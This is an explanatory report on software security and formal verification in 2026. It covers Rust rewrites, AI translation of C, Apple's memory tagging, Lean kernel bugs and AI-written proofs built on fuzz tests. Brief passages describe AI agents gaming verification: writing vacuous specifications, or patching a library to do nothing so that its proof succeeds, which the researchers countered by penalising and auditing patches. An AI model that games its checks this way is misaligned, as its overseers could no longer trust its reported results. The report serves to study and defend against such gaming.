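Google's strategy is to write new code in safe languages and let old code improve gradually as people find and fix its flaws. AI makes that gradual approach to old code riskier. The Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in the spring of 2026 included two that were 15 and 20 years old. If many such flaws survive in old C++ code, attackers with similar AI models can look for them too, and writing new code in safe languages won't stop them.

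### What the Rust compiler does not catch

An audit for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, shows what kinds of vulnerability remain in Rust code. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, decided to replace the GNU coreutils, small C programs that copy, delete and sort files, with a Rust version called uutils. It hired the security company Zellic to examine the new programs between December 2025 and March 2026. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic identified 113 issues.

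Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs, most of them from the audit, and corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* goes through them by type. None was a memory-safety flaw, and neither Rust's compiler nor its standard linter caught any of them.

The largest group involved timing. A program would check a file and then act on it by name, but another user of the computer could replace the file between the two steps. Rust has no rule against this, because the program uses its own memory correctly. corrode argues that this mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust than in C, since the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library look up the file name again each time. The most serious flaw let a local attacker run code with full control of the system.

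Other flaws came from small differences between the old and new programs. The Rust version of `kill`, which stops running programs, responded to one command by signalling every program the user could see, whereas the GNU version treated the command as incomplete. The Rust version of `sort` stopped completely if a list contained a file name with unusual characters. Scripts that relied on the old behaviour could break or do damage.

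Ubuntu 26.04 therefore kept the GNU versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files, and Canonical planned to complete the switch in the next release. The Rust rewrite still had a clear benefit, because the auditors found no memory errors in it, while the GNU programs had overruns and other memory errors over a comparable period of development. But the GNU programs also contained decades of fixes for other mistakes, and the Rust developers had to redo those fixes.

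### Translating C into Rust with AI

Rewriting old software by hand is expensive. Wallach, who runs DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR aims to translate C into Rust automatically, to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer.

Simple translation has been possible for years. A tool called c2rust converts C line by line, but the result keeps C's bare memory addresses, so it must be marked unsafe. Wallach's example is a C program of a few lines that greets the user by name. The converted version is many times longer and still fails if the user gives no name. Because it does nearly all its work in unsafe code, Rust's rules offer it almost no protection.

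Language models can produce much better code. Wallach also shows a small C password checker that reserves eight bytes for the user's entry, so a long entry can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was correct. Google's Gemini translated the program into short, safe Rust without this flaw.

This example also shows why checking a translation is difficult. A faithful translation would have let in anyone who typed a suitable long entry, as the original did. The translator has to remove the program's mistakes while preserving its intended behaviour, but for old software the code is often the only record of what was intended.

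In practice, researchers mostly check translations with tests. *SACTOR* (2026) translates C programs into Rust one function at a time, and after each step it tests whether the mix of C and Rust still works. It produces a plain translation and one in idiomatic Rust, the style an experienced Rust programmer would use. On 50 samples from the CRust-Bench benchmark, the average success rate was 85% for the plain version and 52% for the idiomatic one. On libogg, a real library for audio and video files, SACTOR translated everything into plain Rust and, using GPT-5, up to 78% into idiomatic Rust. The idiomatic figures matter more for security, because a translation that imitates C closely tends to need more unsafe code.

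Tests can miss errors in a translation, just as they can in a patch. Many old programs have few tests, and Wallach considers it harder to gather evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate one into the other. For this reason, one of the TRACTOR teams, led by the company Galois, is building two tools. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes CRISP, which rewrites the code in small steps using both language models and conventional analysis, and CLEAR, which is meant to guarantee that the result is correct.

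TRACTOR's six teams started in June 2025, and by early 2026 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates them, had tested them only on small C programs written for the purpose. Wallach said it was too early to call any team a winner. Agents can now translate some much larger programs with occasional human help, but passing a project's existing tests is much weaker evidence than maintainers would want before discarding code they have used for decades.

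### Apple's memory tagging

Memory tagging can protect existing C and C++ code without translating it into another language. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system that the company spent five years developing and introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The system covers the kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 70 other system programs. Apple has since brought it to Macs with the M5 chip.

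The system combines tags with allocators that keep different types of data apart. Tags separate small blocks of the same type, which the allocators cannot do because they work on whole 16-kilobyte pages. Neighbouring blocks always get different tags, so an overrun into the next block fails. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so a program that still has the old address can no longer use it. This stops many use-after-free flaws, which bounds checks cannot catch.

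A tag has four bits, so it can have at most 16 values. An attacker who reaches a more distant block with a random tag has about a 1 in 16 chance of a match. If the attack needs two matches in a row, the chance falls to about 1 in 256, and each failure ends the program and leaves a record. But an attacker who can discover the tags does not need to guess. Researchers had already found a way to do this on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny differences in how long the processor took. Apple designed its chips so that tags do not affect these timings, and it frequently resets the generator that chooses the tags.

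Apple also rejected a faster mode in which the processor reports a mismatch slightly late, because an attacker could use the delay. Its own design checks each access immediately. Apple describes the effect on speed as minimal but gives no percentage. The system also takes up space on the chip and uses memory to store the tags.

Apple's attack team tested it by trying to rebuild exploits that spyware makers had used against iPhones. These exploits typically chain several flaws together. The team could not get any of the chains to work again, even after replacing the old flaws with new ones. Some overruns within a single block can still get through, but Apple considers them extremely rare.

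### Hardened systems against AI attackers

Apple finished those tests before the strongest current models existed. In late April 2026, the security company Calif used Claude Mythos Preview to help find two flaws in macOS. About a week later, it had an exploit that worked on an M5 Mac with the new protection turned on and gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Calif called it the first public exploit of its kind, and Apple had fixed the flaws by late July, according to *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* (Dang, 2026).

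Calif, a small company, needed only days to defeat a protection that Apple had spent years building. But the attacker must already be able to run programs on the Mac, so the exploit alone would not let a stranger in from the internet. Human experts also did an important part of the work. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but that getting around such a new defence without human help remained difficult.

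AI has also helped researchers get into Exclaves, parts of Apple's systems that stay isolated even if an attacker controls the kernel. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the summary of a forthcoming conference talk by Stefan Esser. One flaw gave Esser's team a foothold on older devices. An AI agent then kept finding flaws until the team could run its own code on the newest devices. It is unclear from the summary how much of this the agent did alone.

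Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines code from web pages, by altering the shared templates that JavaScript objects rely on. Mozilla locked the templates by default rather than fixing each case separately. When it later used AI agents to look for flaws in Firefox, the logs showed many attempts to use this route, but the lock blocked them. The agents did escape another barrier, which isolates third-party libraries within the browser, because the code that checked data crossing it had a gap.

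*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a memory-safe language also limited the damage. The model found a memory-safety flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps customers apart when they share a cloud computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of the unsafe operations needed to control the hardware. A hostile customer could easily have used it to crash the shared computer. The model could not turn it into a working exploit, although a stronger model or a human expert might have managed to.

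These cases suggest that a rule that blocks an entire route of attack, like Firefox's locked templates, holds up better against AI than a defence that mainly makes exploits laborious to write, because AI reduces the labour. The evidence is thin, though, and probably biased towards successful break-ins, because researchers publish exploits that work but rarely report failed attempts. Mozilla's logs, unusually, also record the failures.

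The number of patches also does not show whether memory tagging works, because tagging makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them from the code. Apple's September 2026 updates fixed 273 CVEs, a total that Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) linked to AI-assisted discovery. A total that large is compatible with the protection working well.

### Software that nobody rebuilds

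Compiler checks protect a program only if someone recompiles it. If the image library is part of an old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business, the library's caption flaw will remain. The same is true if a company has the finished program but not its source code. Memory tagging requires a recent processor, and outside developers have to turn on Apple's version for their own apps. Wallach says the main difficulty with hardware protection is that it does nothing for computers already in use.

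Where developers can rebuild the software, it makes sense to start with the parts that read files and messages from strangers. Wallach says handwritten code for reading such input is arguably the source of 80% of the CVEs in C and C++ programs. Chromium's developers have already switched to Rust code for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. A flaw in the new code could still make the browser misread a file, and other parts of the program might then make a wrong security decision.

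## How software is proved correct and what a proof takes for granted

A proof can establish, before a program runs, that it will never attempt to write outside its memory, whereas a bounds check stops such an attempt at run time. But proofs used to take so much expert labour that few programs had one, and every proof rests on assumptions that may be false.

### A loop that copies *n* bytes

Suppose a program reserves a buffer, a block of memory with room for 16 bytes, at positions 0 to 15. A function copies *n* bytes into it, one at a time:

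```
requires n ≤ 16
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = source[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The first line is a precondition, which must be true whenever another part of the program calls this function. The variable *i* counts the bytes copied so far and is also the position of the next write. We want to prove that every write lands between positions 0 and 15.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the "while" line, however many passes it has made. Here it is

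0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*

Three short arguments complete the proof:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because *i* is 0 and a number of bytes cannot be negative.
2. Each pass keeps it true. A pass begins only if *i* is less than *n*. Both are whole numbers, so *i* + 1 is at most *n*.
3. Each write is safe. When the program writes, *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*, and *n* is at most 16. So *i* is at most 15.

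The same three arguments would work for a buffer of a billion bytes, which nobody could test at every length. If the code is wrong, the argument that depends on the mistake fails. For example, if the programmer had typed "while i ≤ n", the third argument would fail because *i* could be 16, one position past the end.

The loop also reads from the source. If the source holds fewer than *n* bytes, the function also copies whatever lies next to the source in memory, which might be a password. A full proof of memory safety therefore needs a second precondition, that the source holds at least *n* bytes.

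Preconditions move some of the work to the callers. A caller that takes *n* from a file must check it first, because the verifier will reject the caller if it cannot prove that *n* is at most 16. Nothing enforces the precondition on callers outside the verified part of the program.

Suppose the 16 bytes are a customer's card number, and the program copies them into a page for a different customer. The proof is still valid, because it concerns only *i*, *n* and the sizes of two blocks of memory, not who owns the data. To rule out this flaw, someone would have to add a precondition that the logged-in user owns the data, and every caller would then have to satisfy it.

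### Three kinds of verifier

Verification tools differ in how much of such an argument they find by themselves, and in how far their result reaches.

A bounded model checker needs the least help. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes how the tool writes out the program's steps up to a fixed depth *k*, adds the claim that something goes wrong, and passes the resulting formula to a solver. Any values the solver finds that make the formula true are an input that makes the program fail. Without the precondition on *n*, 17 passes through the copying loop are enough to reveal the flaw, at *n* = 17. With the precondition, no run makes more than 16 passes, so a slightly deeper search covers every case and amounts to a proof. But if a loop can run for billions of passes, the tool may show only that the first few hundred are safe.

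Some tools can overcome this limit with *k*-induction. They check that the first *k* passes are safe, then check that after any *k* consecutive safe passes, the next one must also be safe. When *k* is 1, this is essentially the argument about the copying loop.

Automated deductive verifiers can check a loop for any number of passes. Examples are Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, and Verus, which works on Rust. The programmer writes the preconditions and invariants, and the tool turns them into formulas like the three arguments above and gives them to a solver. The copying loop would need only a few extra lines. In larger programs the solver often gets stuck, and the programmer has to supply intermediate steps. Users also have to trust the solver and the tool's translation of the program, both large pieces of software.

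Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, can express almost any mathematical statement, including one about a whole compiler. People or AI systems write the proof with some automatic help, and a comparatively small part of the assistant, the kernel, checks every step. Historically, this method took the most labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

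| Kind of tool | Examples | What success establishes | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checker | CBMC, ESBMC, Kani | No violation within a fixed number of steps | The property and the limit |
| Deductive verifier | Dafny, Verus | The property holds for every allowed input | The property, preconditions, invariants and some hints |
| Proof assistant | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle | The same, with a kernel checking each step | The property and, until recently, most of the argument |

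The boundaries between verification tools are becoming less sharp. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes an experimental feature that lets programmers write preconditions and loop invariants inside Lean programs, much as in Dafny. The feature then tries to prove the resulting proof obligations automatically.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers proved in Isabelle that the code matches its specification for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. The developers reported in 2009 that the project took about 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on reusable tools and methods. At that rate, verifying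 Google's billion lines of C++ would take more than two million person-years.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, verified in Rocq. An ordinary compiler can contain a bug that turns a correct program into a faulty one. CompCert's main theorem rules this out by showing that the compiled program does only what the source code allows. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

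That theorem covers only programs whose behaviour the C language defines, and C does not define what happens after an overrun. If the image library still lacked its caption check, CompCert would compile it without an error or warning, and the theorem would not guarantee how the library behaved when it opened a malicious photograph.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues tested CompCert alongside other C compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. They reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers, including GCC and LLVM, which most of the industry uses. CompCert had bugs too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover, mainly the front end that reads the source code. They tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no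 program that it compiled wrongly.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong answers. All 16 were outside the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct: eleven were in the thin layer of code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification.

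### The trusted base, part by part

The trusted base of a software proof usually includes the specification, a model of the machine, the compiler, the unverified code around the program and the proof checker. lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct in early 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, presented it in the lecture *Lean* (2026) with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Within weeks of its completion, lean-zip had problems with two of the trusted parts listed above.

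One of lean-zip's main theorems is that if the library compresses any data smaller than a gibibyte and then decompresses the result, it gets the original back. A library that returned its input unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem. Nor does the theorem cover compressed files that somebody else made, which are what an attacker would send. Other proofs in lean-zip deal with the compression format itself, but a reader has to examine all the theorem statements together to know what they rule out.

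*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead a Claude agent to give up, then gave the agent AFL++, several sanitizers and a server. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried almost 106 million inputs. They found no memory-safety flaw in lean-zip's own code, but they found two faults that its proofs did not cover.

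The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A small file could give the size of its contents as exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the size of the file itself.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs. To reserve *n* bytes, the runtime added 24 more for bookkeeping. If *n* was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write far more data than it had reserved space for. Every version of Lean at the time had this flaw.

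The post fairly compares the outcome to CompCert's, but the absence of memory-safety flaws is not much evidence that the theorems helped. Lean is a memory-safe language, and the unproved archive code had no memory-safety flaws either. lean-zip's theorems address faults such as decompressing a file into the wrong data, which the sanitizers would not have detected.

The runtime flaw also shows why a model of the machine must allow for numbers that wrap around. Suppose the copying function could start at any position in its buffer, and a caller checked that the starting position plus *n* was at most 16. With 32-bit numbers, a start of 10 and an *n* of 4,294,967,290 add up to 4, so the check would pass. A proof that treated these as ordinary whole numbers would wrongly show that the caller was safe. Most serious tools model this wrapping, but any model leaves something out. Yang's random programs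 revealed that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. A proof based on a model that omits timing cannot rule out timing leaks, like the one that revealed memory tags on Pixel phones.

A proof about the compiled program, like a verified compiler, removes the need to take the compiler on trust. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but researchers later extended the guarantee to the machine code. In October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof about the whole run of an ordinary Linux program for x86 processors, including its standard C library. Such a proof works for any programming language, but it depends on the model of the x86 instruction set, which is notably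 more complicated than that of simpler processors.

### The Lean bug of summer 2026

A mistake in a proof checker casts doubt on every proof the checker has accepted. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it, although it was wrong.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Definitions in Lean can have parameters, such as the type of the items in a list, and some definitions have parameters that their contents never use. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped these unused parameters without checking them, so someone could hide an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then make Lean accept a proof of anything. Ordinary Lean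 source could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of processing rejects the invalid expression. The false proof used a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the repaired version to the same day. The bug received a CVE record with a severity score of 6.8, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*.

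Lean's users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main such checker. That version made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

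Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind, but argued that storing complete proofs for other programs to check makes the kernel too complex.

Later evidence supports independent checkers better than the Collatz case did. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam later reported three further ways to prove a contradiction, and nanoda accepted the false proof in only one. In another, a 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow led to a use-after-free flaw inside the proof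 checker, which made a false proof possible. According to the Lean Language Reference, all three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources.

Lean began to include four additional checkers in October (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless the set theory behind the proof is contradictory. Con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so the extra check takes users little time.

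Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same method. A bug in Lean's runtime might make con-leche give a wrong result, but the same bug is very unlikely to exist in Rust's runtime. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is slightly circular, though a kernel bug would matter only if it affected that particular proof.

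Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being explicitly asked to. Even so, *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for both.

### Two answers from one string function

Researchers at Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the fault concerned a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a faster compiled version, and the two should always give the same result.

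The researchers asked for one byte of a string at an extremely large position. The logical definition correctly gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Lean lets users accept the result of compiled code as a step in a proof, so by computing the slice both ways, the researchers "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. From this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

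The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the correctness of the compiled code. But a user who looked only at the check marks in the editor would have seen nothing wrong. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety flaw in the function about three hours after the report, and made the two versions agree five days later.

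### Four tests for an AI-written proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out how to judge such proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Buzzard's four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists together, amount to these:

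1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily the first test can go wrong. Under the theorem, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the same claim about all natural numbers is false. Lean compiles the statement anyway, though it would reject any proof of it.

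An expert would notice this quickly, but other statements are much longer. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

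Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to endorse the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third test looks for gaps in the argument, such as a placeholder where a step should be or an extra assumption like the one in Trail of Bits' "proof". Lean can report both. For the fourth test, users can run the additional checkers.

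For software, unlike pure mathematics, someone must also establish that the program in the proof is the program people run. If an AI system describes a C library in Lean, a proof about that description may pass all four of Buzzard's tests even though the library has a flaw.

### Why specifications are now the harder part

AI has made proofs much cheaper to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research is 20 times harder, which is a guess, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. This compares human labour with elapsed time on an unknown number of computers, so it exaggerates the saving in cost, but the saving is still very large.

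Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has therefore moved to specifications and models, which means deciding what to prove and how to represent the program. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise and so benefits if customers agree, but their evidence comes largely from other researchers' benchmarks.

One of these, FaithformBench, deliberately gave AI systems false statements to formalise. One statement was that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system wrote this in Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the statement covers no cases and Lean will accept a proof of it.

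This is more dangerous than Buzzard's example, where the mistake made the theorem impossible to prove. If the copying loop's precondition required *n* to be both at most 16 and greater than 20, for example, a verifier would approve any code, because no call could meet the condition. An AI agent whose reward depends on completing proofs has an incentive to write specifications like this. Verifying at least one realistic caller would expose the problem.

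In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of its formal versions of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Some specifications that language models wrote for Verus left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other models that reviewed the specifications missed a quarter of these failures, so review by a second model helps but does not replace an expert.

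Models of existing programs have similar problems. SysMoBench asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude wrote what was essentially a textbook model of the method etcd uses, which had little to do with etcd's actual code. Nearly all the formal models that leading AI models wrote were valid in form, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real programs.

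Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules instead, preferably with a verified translator. If a rule is wrong, engineers can correct it once and the fix applies to every program. Fuzzing is a check that takes less work. Engineers run the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which tests the proof's assumption that the two behave the same way.

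Specification is more of a bottleneck for some flaws than for others. Memory safety means nearly the same thing in every program, so a tool can supply most of the specification automatically, including what counts as an overrun. Rules about invoices differ from one shop to the next, so people have to specify them for each shop.

Even a standard property can permit more than a user would expect. Runtime Verification proved that, for every input, a Rust parser for the Linux kernel returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, and never does anything undefined. The proof rules out memory-safety flaws, but the theorem would still hold if an input made the parser run forever.

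## Proofs written by language models for existing software

Language models can now write most of a proof about existing software, and one project has covered parts of more than a hundred open-source libraries. In most such projects, people still spend much of their time deciding exactly what to prove. The largest project avoided that work by reusing fuzz tests, which limits what its proofs cover.

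### Proposing, checking and revising

Suppose an agent has to prove that the copying loop never writes outside its 16-byte buffer. It needs a loop invariant, and its first guess is *i* < *n*. The verifier rejects this, because if *n* is 0, then *i* and *n* are equal when the program first reaches the loop. The agent reads the error message and changes the invariant to *i* ≤ *n*, which the verifier accepts. In a large program the agent repeats this cycle many times, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

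Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because a model does little harm if it makes things up. The proof checker rejects an invalid step and the agent has to try again. Bugs in the checker, like the one in Lean, are a rare exception.

A proof checker does not report an error when the specification is wrong, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the specification, not whether the specification matches what the programmer wanted. Suppose the agent must also prove that the function copies correctly, and specifies this as "the function writes exactly *n* bytes". A function that wrote *n* zeros would meet that specification, and the checker would accept the proof.

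People now work mostly on the statements and definitions. When the company Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper, these took most of the human labour and went through dozens of rounds of review, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. A theorem of a few lines is easy to review, but reviewing a whole cryptographic protocol can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

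In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work in the same way. Their agents proved memory safety for parts of liblzma, a library that unpacks compressed files, and needed 1,595 sessions for its function `lzma_decode`. People controlled the specifications, and whenever they approved a change to one, the agents updated the proofs that depended on it.

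Another option is to test a specification before anyone tries to prove it. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a tool that adds annotations to C functions, stating which memory each function may use. The tool picks a function, asks a model for an annotation, tests it and asks again if the test fails. Each test sets up memory as the annotation requires, runs the function and checks at every stage how the function uses that memory. This catches annotations that disagree with the code, but an annotation that accurately describes faulty code will pass.

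### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A fuzzing harness already implies a specification, which is that the program should survive every input it receives. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that develops verification methods, built on this idea in a study that they published in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, who are critical of the approach, describe how the system works:

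1. It compiles the library, an existing OSS-Fuzz harness and, for C and C++ code, two sanitizers into one program for RISC-V processors, which have a fairly simple instruction set.
2. It combines the program's machine code with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. From these it automatically generates a theorem stating that the fuzz test always passes.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
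4. If the agent finds a real flaw, it patches the library. The system generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one instead.

The sanitizers make the theorem much stronger because they also stop the program at overruns that would not otherwise crash it, so the agent has to prove that none of these overruns can happen.

Some harnesses contain further checks, and the theorem covers those too. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never fails also shows that decompression restores the original data.

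The researchers obtained proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. Each proof shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). This holds for every response the modelled operating system can give and every way it can arrange memory. The proofs therefore also rule out endless loops, which Runtime Verification's theorem about its Linux parser does not.

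The proofs apply only to programs that are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and statically linked (they contain their own copy of every library function they use). Researchers can raise the 64 MB limit, but they must then regenerate the theorem and repeat the proof.

The theorem covers far more inputs than a fuzzer could try. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, whereas the fuzzers run on lean-zip for 19 hours tried about 106 million inputs. Fuzzing is also unlikely to reach some of the flaws that the agents found, such as those that appear only with inputs tens of megabytes long.

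Like the fuzz test, however, the theorem covers only the code that the harness reaches.

### Hundreds of flaws and 180 million lines of proof

Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The seL4 proof has about 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer relative to the code. Their length matters less than it would for human-written proofs because nobody has to read them, though someone still has to read the harnesses, the theorem statements and the models of the processor and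 operating system.

Along the way, the agents found hundreds of flaws, some of which had gone undetected for years. One, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, received a CVE record. OpenNET reports that the flaws also included logic errors. When an attempted proof fails, the agent can use the point of failure to work out which inputs to try.

An agent could also make the proof easier by changing the library to do almost nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. Such proofs address an unsolved problem in automatic repair. If an agent proves that a patch changes the library's behaviour only for photographs with oversized captions, the patch cannot have damaged the colours in ordinary pictures.

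Where the agent patched a library, the theorem is about the patched version. Anyone still using the original has the flaw and no proof.

The study also included two proofs that established more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it matches a formal description of the behaviour of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

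To check that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

### A theorem that holds for a faulty library

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzzing harness makes a poor specification. They illustrate the problem with a small library they wrote for the purpose, with three functions that open a stream of data, read some of it and close it. The reading function keeps track of its position and should never copy more than what is left, but it compares each request with the length of the whole stream.

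Suppose a stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then asks for another 40. Only 24 are left, but the library checks the request against the full 64, so it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end.

The harness for this library opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read the position is 0, so the remaining length equals the whole length and the faulty comparison gives the right answer. The theorem is therefore true for every input up to 64 MB, even though any program that reads twice can trigger the flaw.

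Lim and colleagues analysed 29 of the 32 libraries in the study whose proofs were public, to see how much real harnesses leave out. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. The researchers then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which called 89.3% on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Library | Lines of code | Functions called by the fuzzing harness | Functions called by the new harness |
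|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | 1,760 | 100% | 100% |
| cjson | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% |
| bzip2 | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
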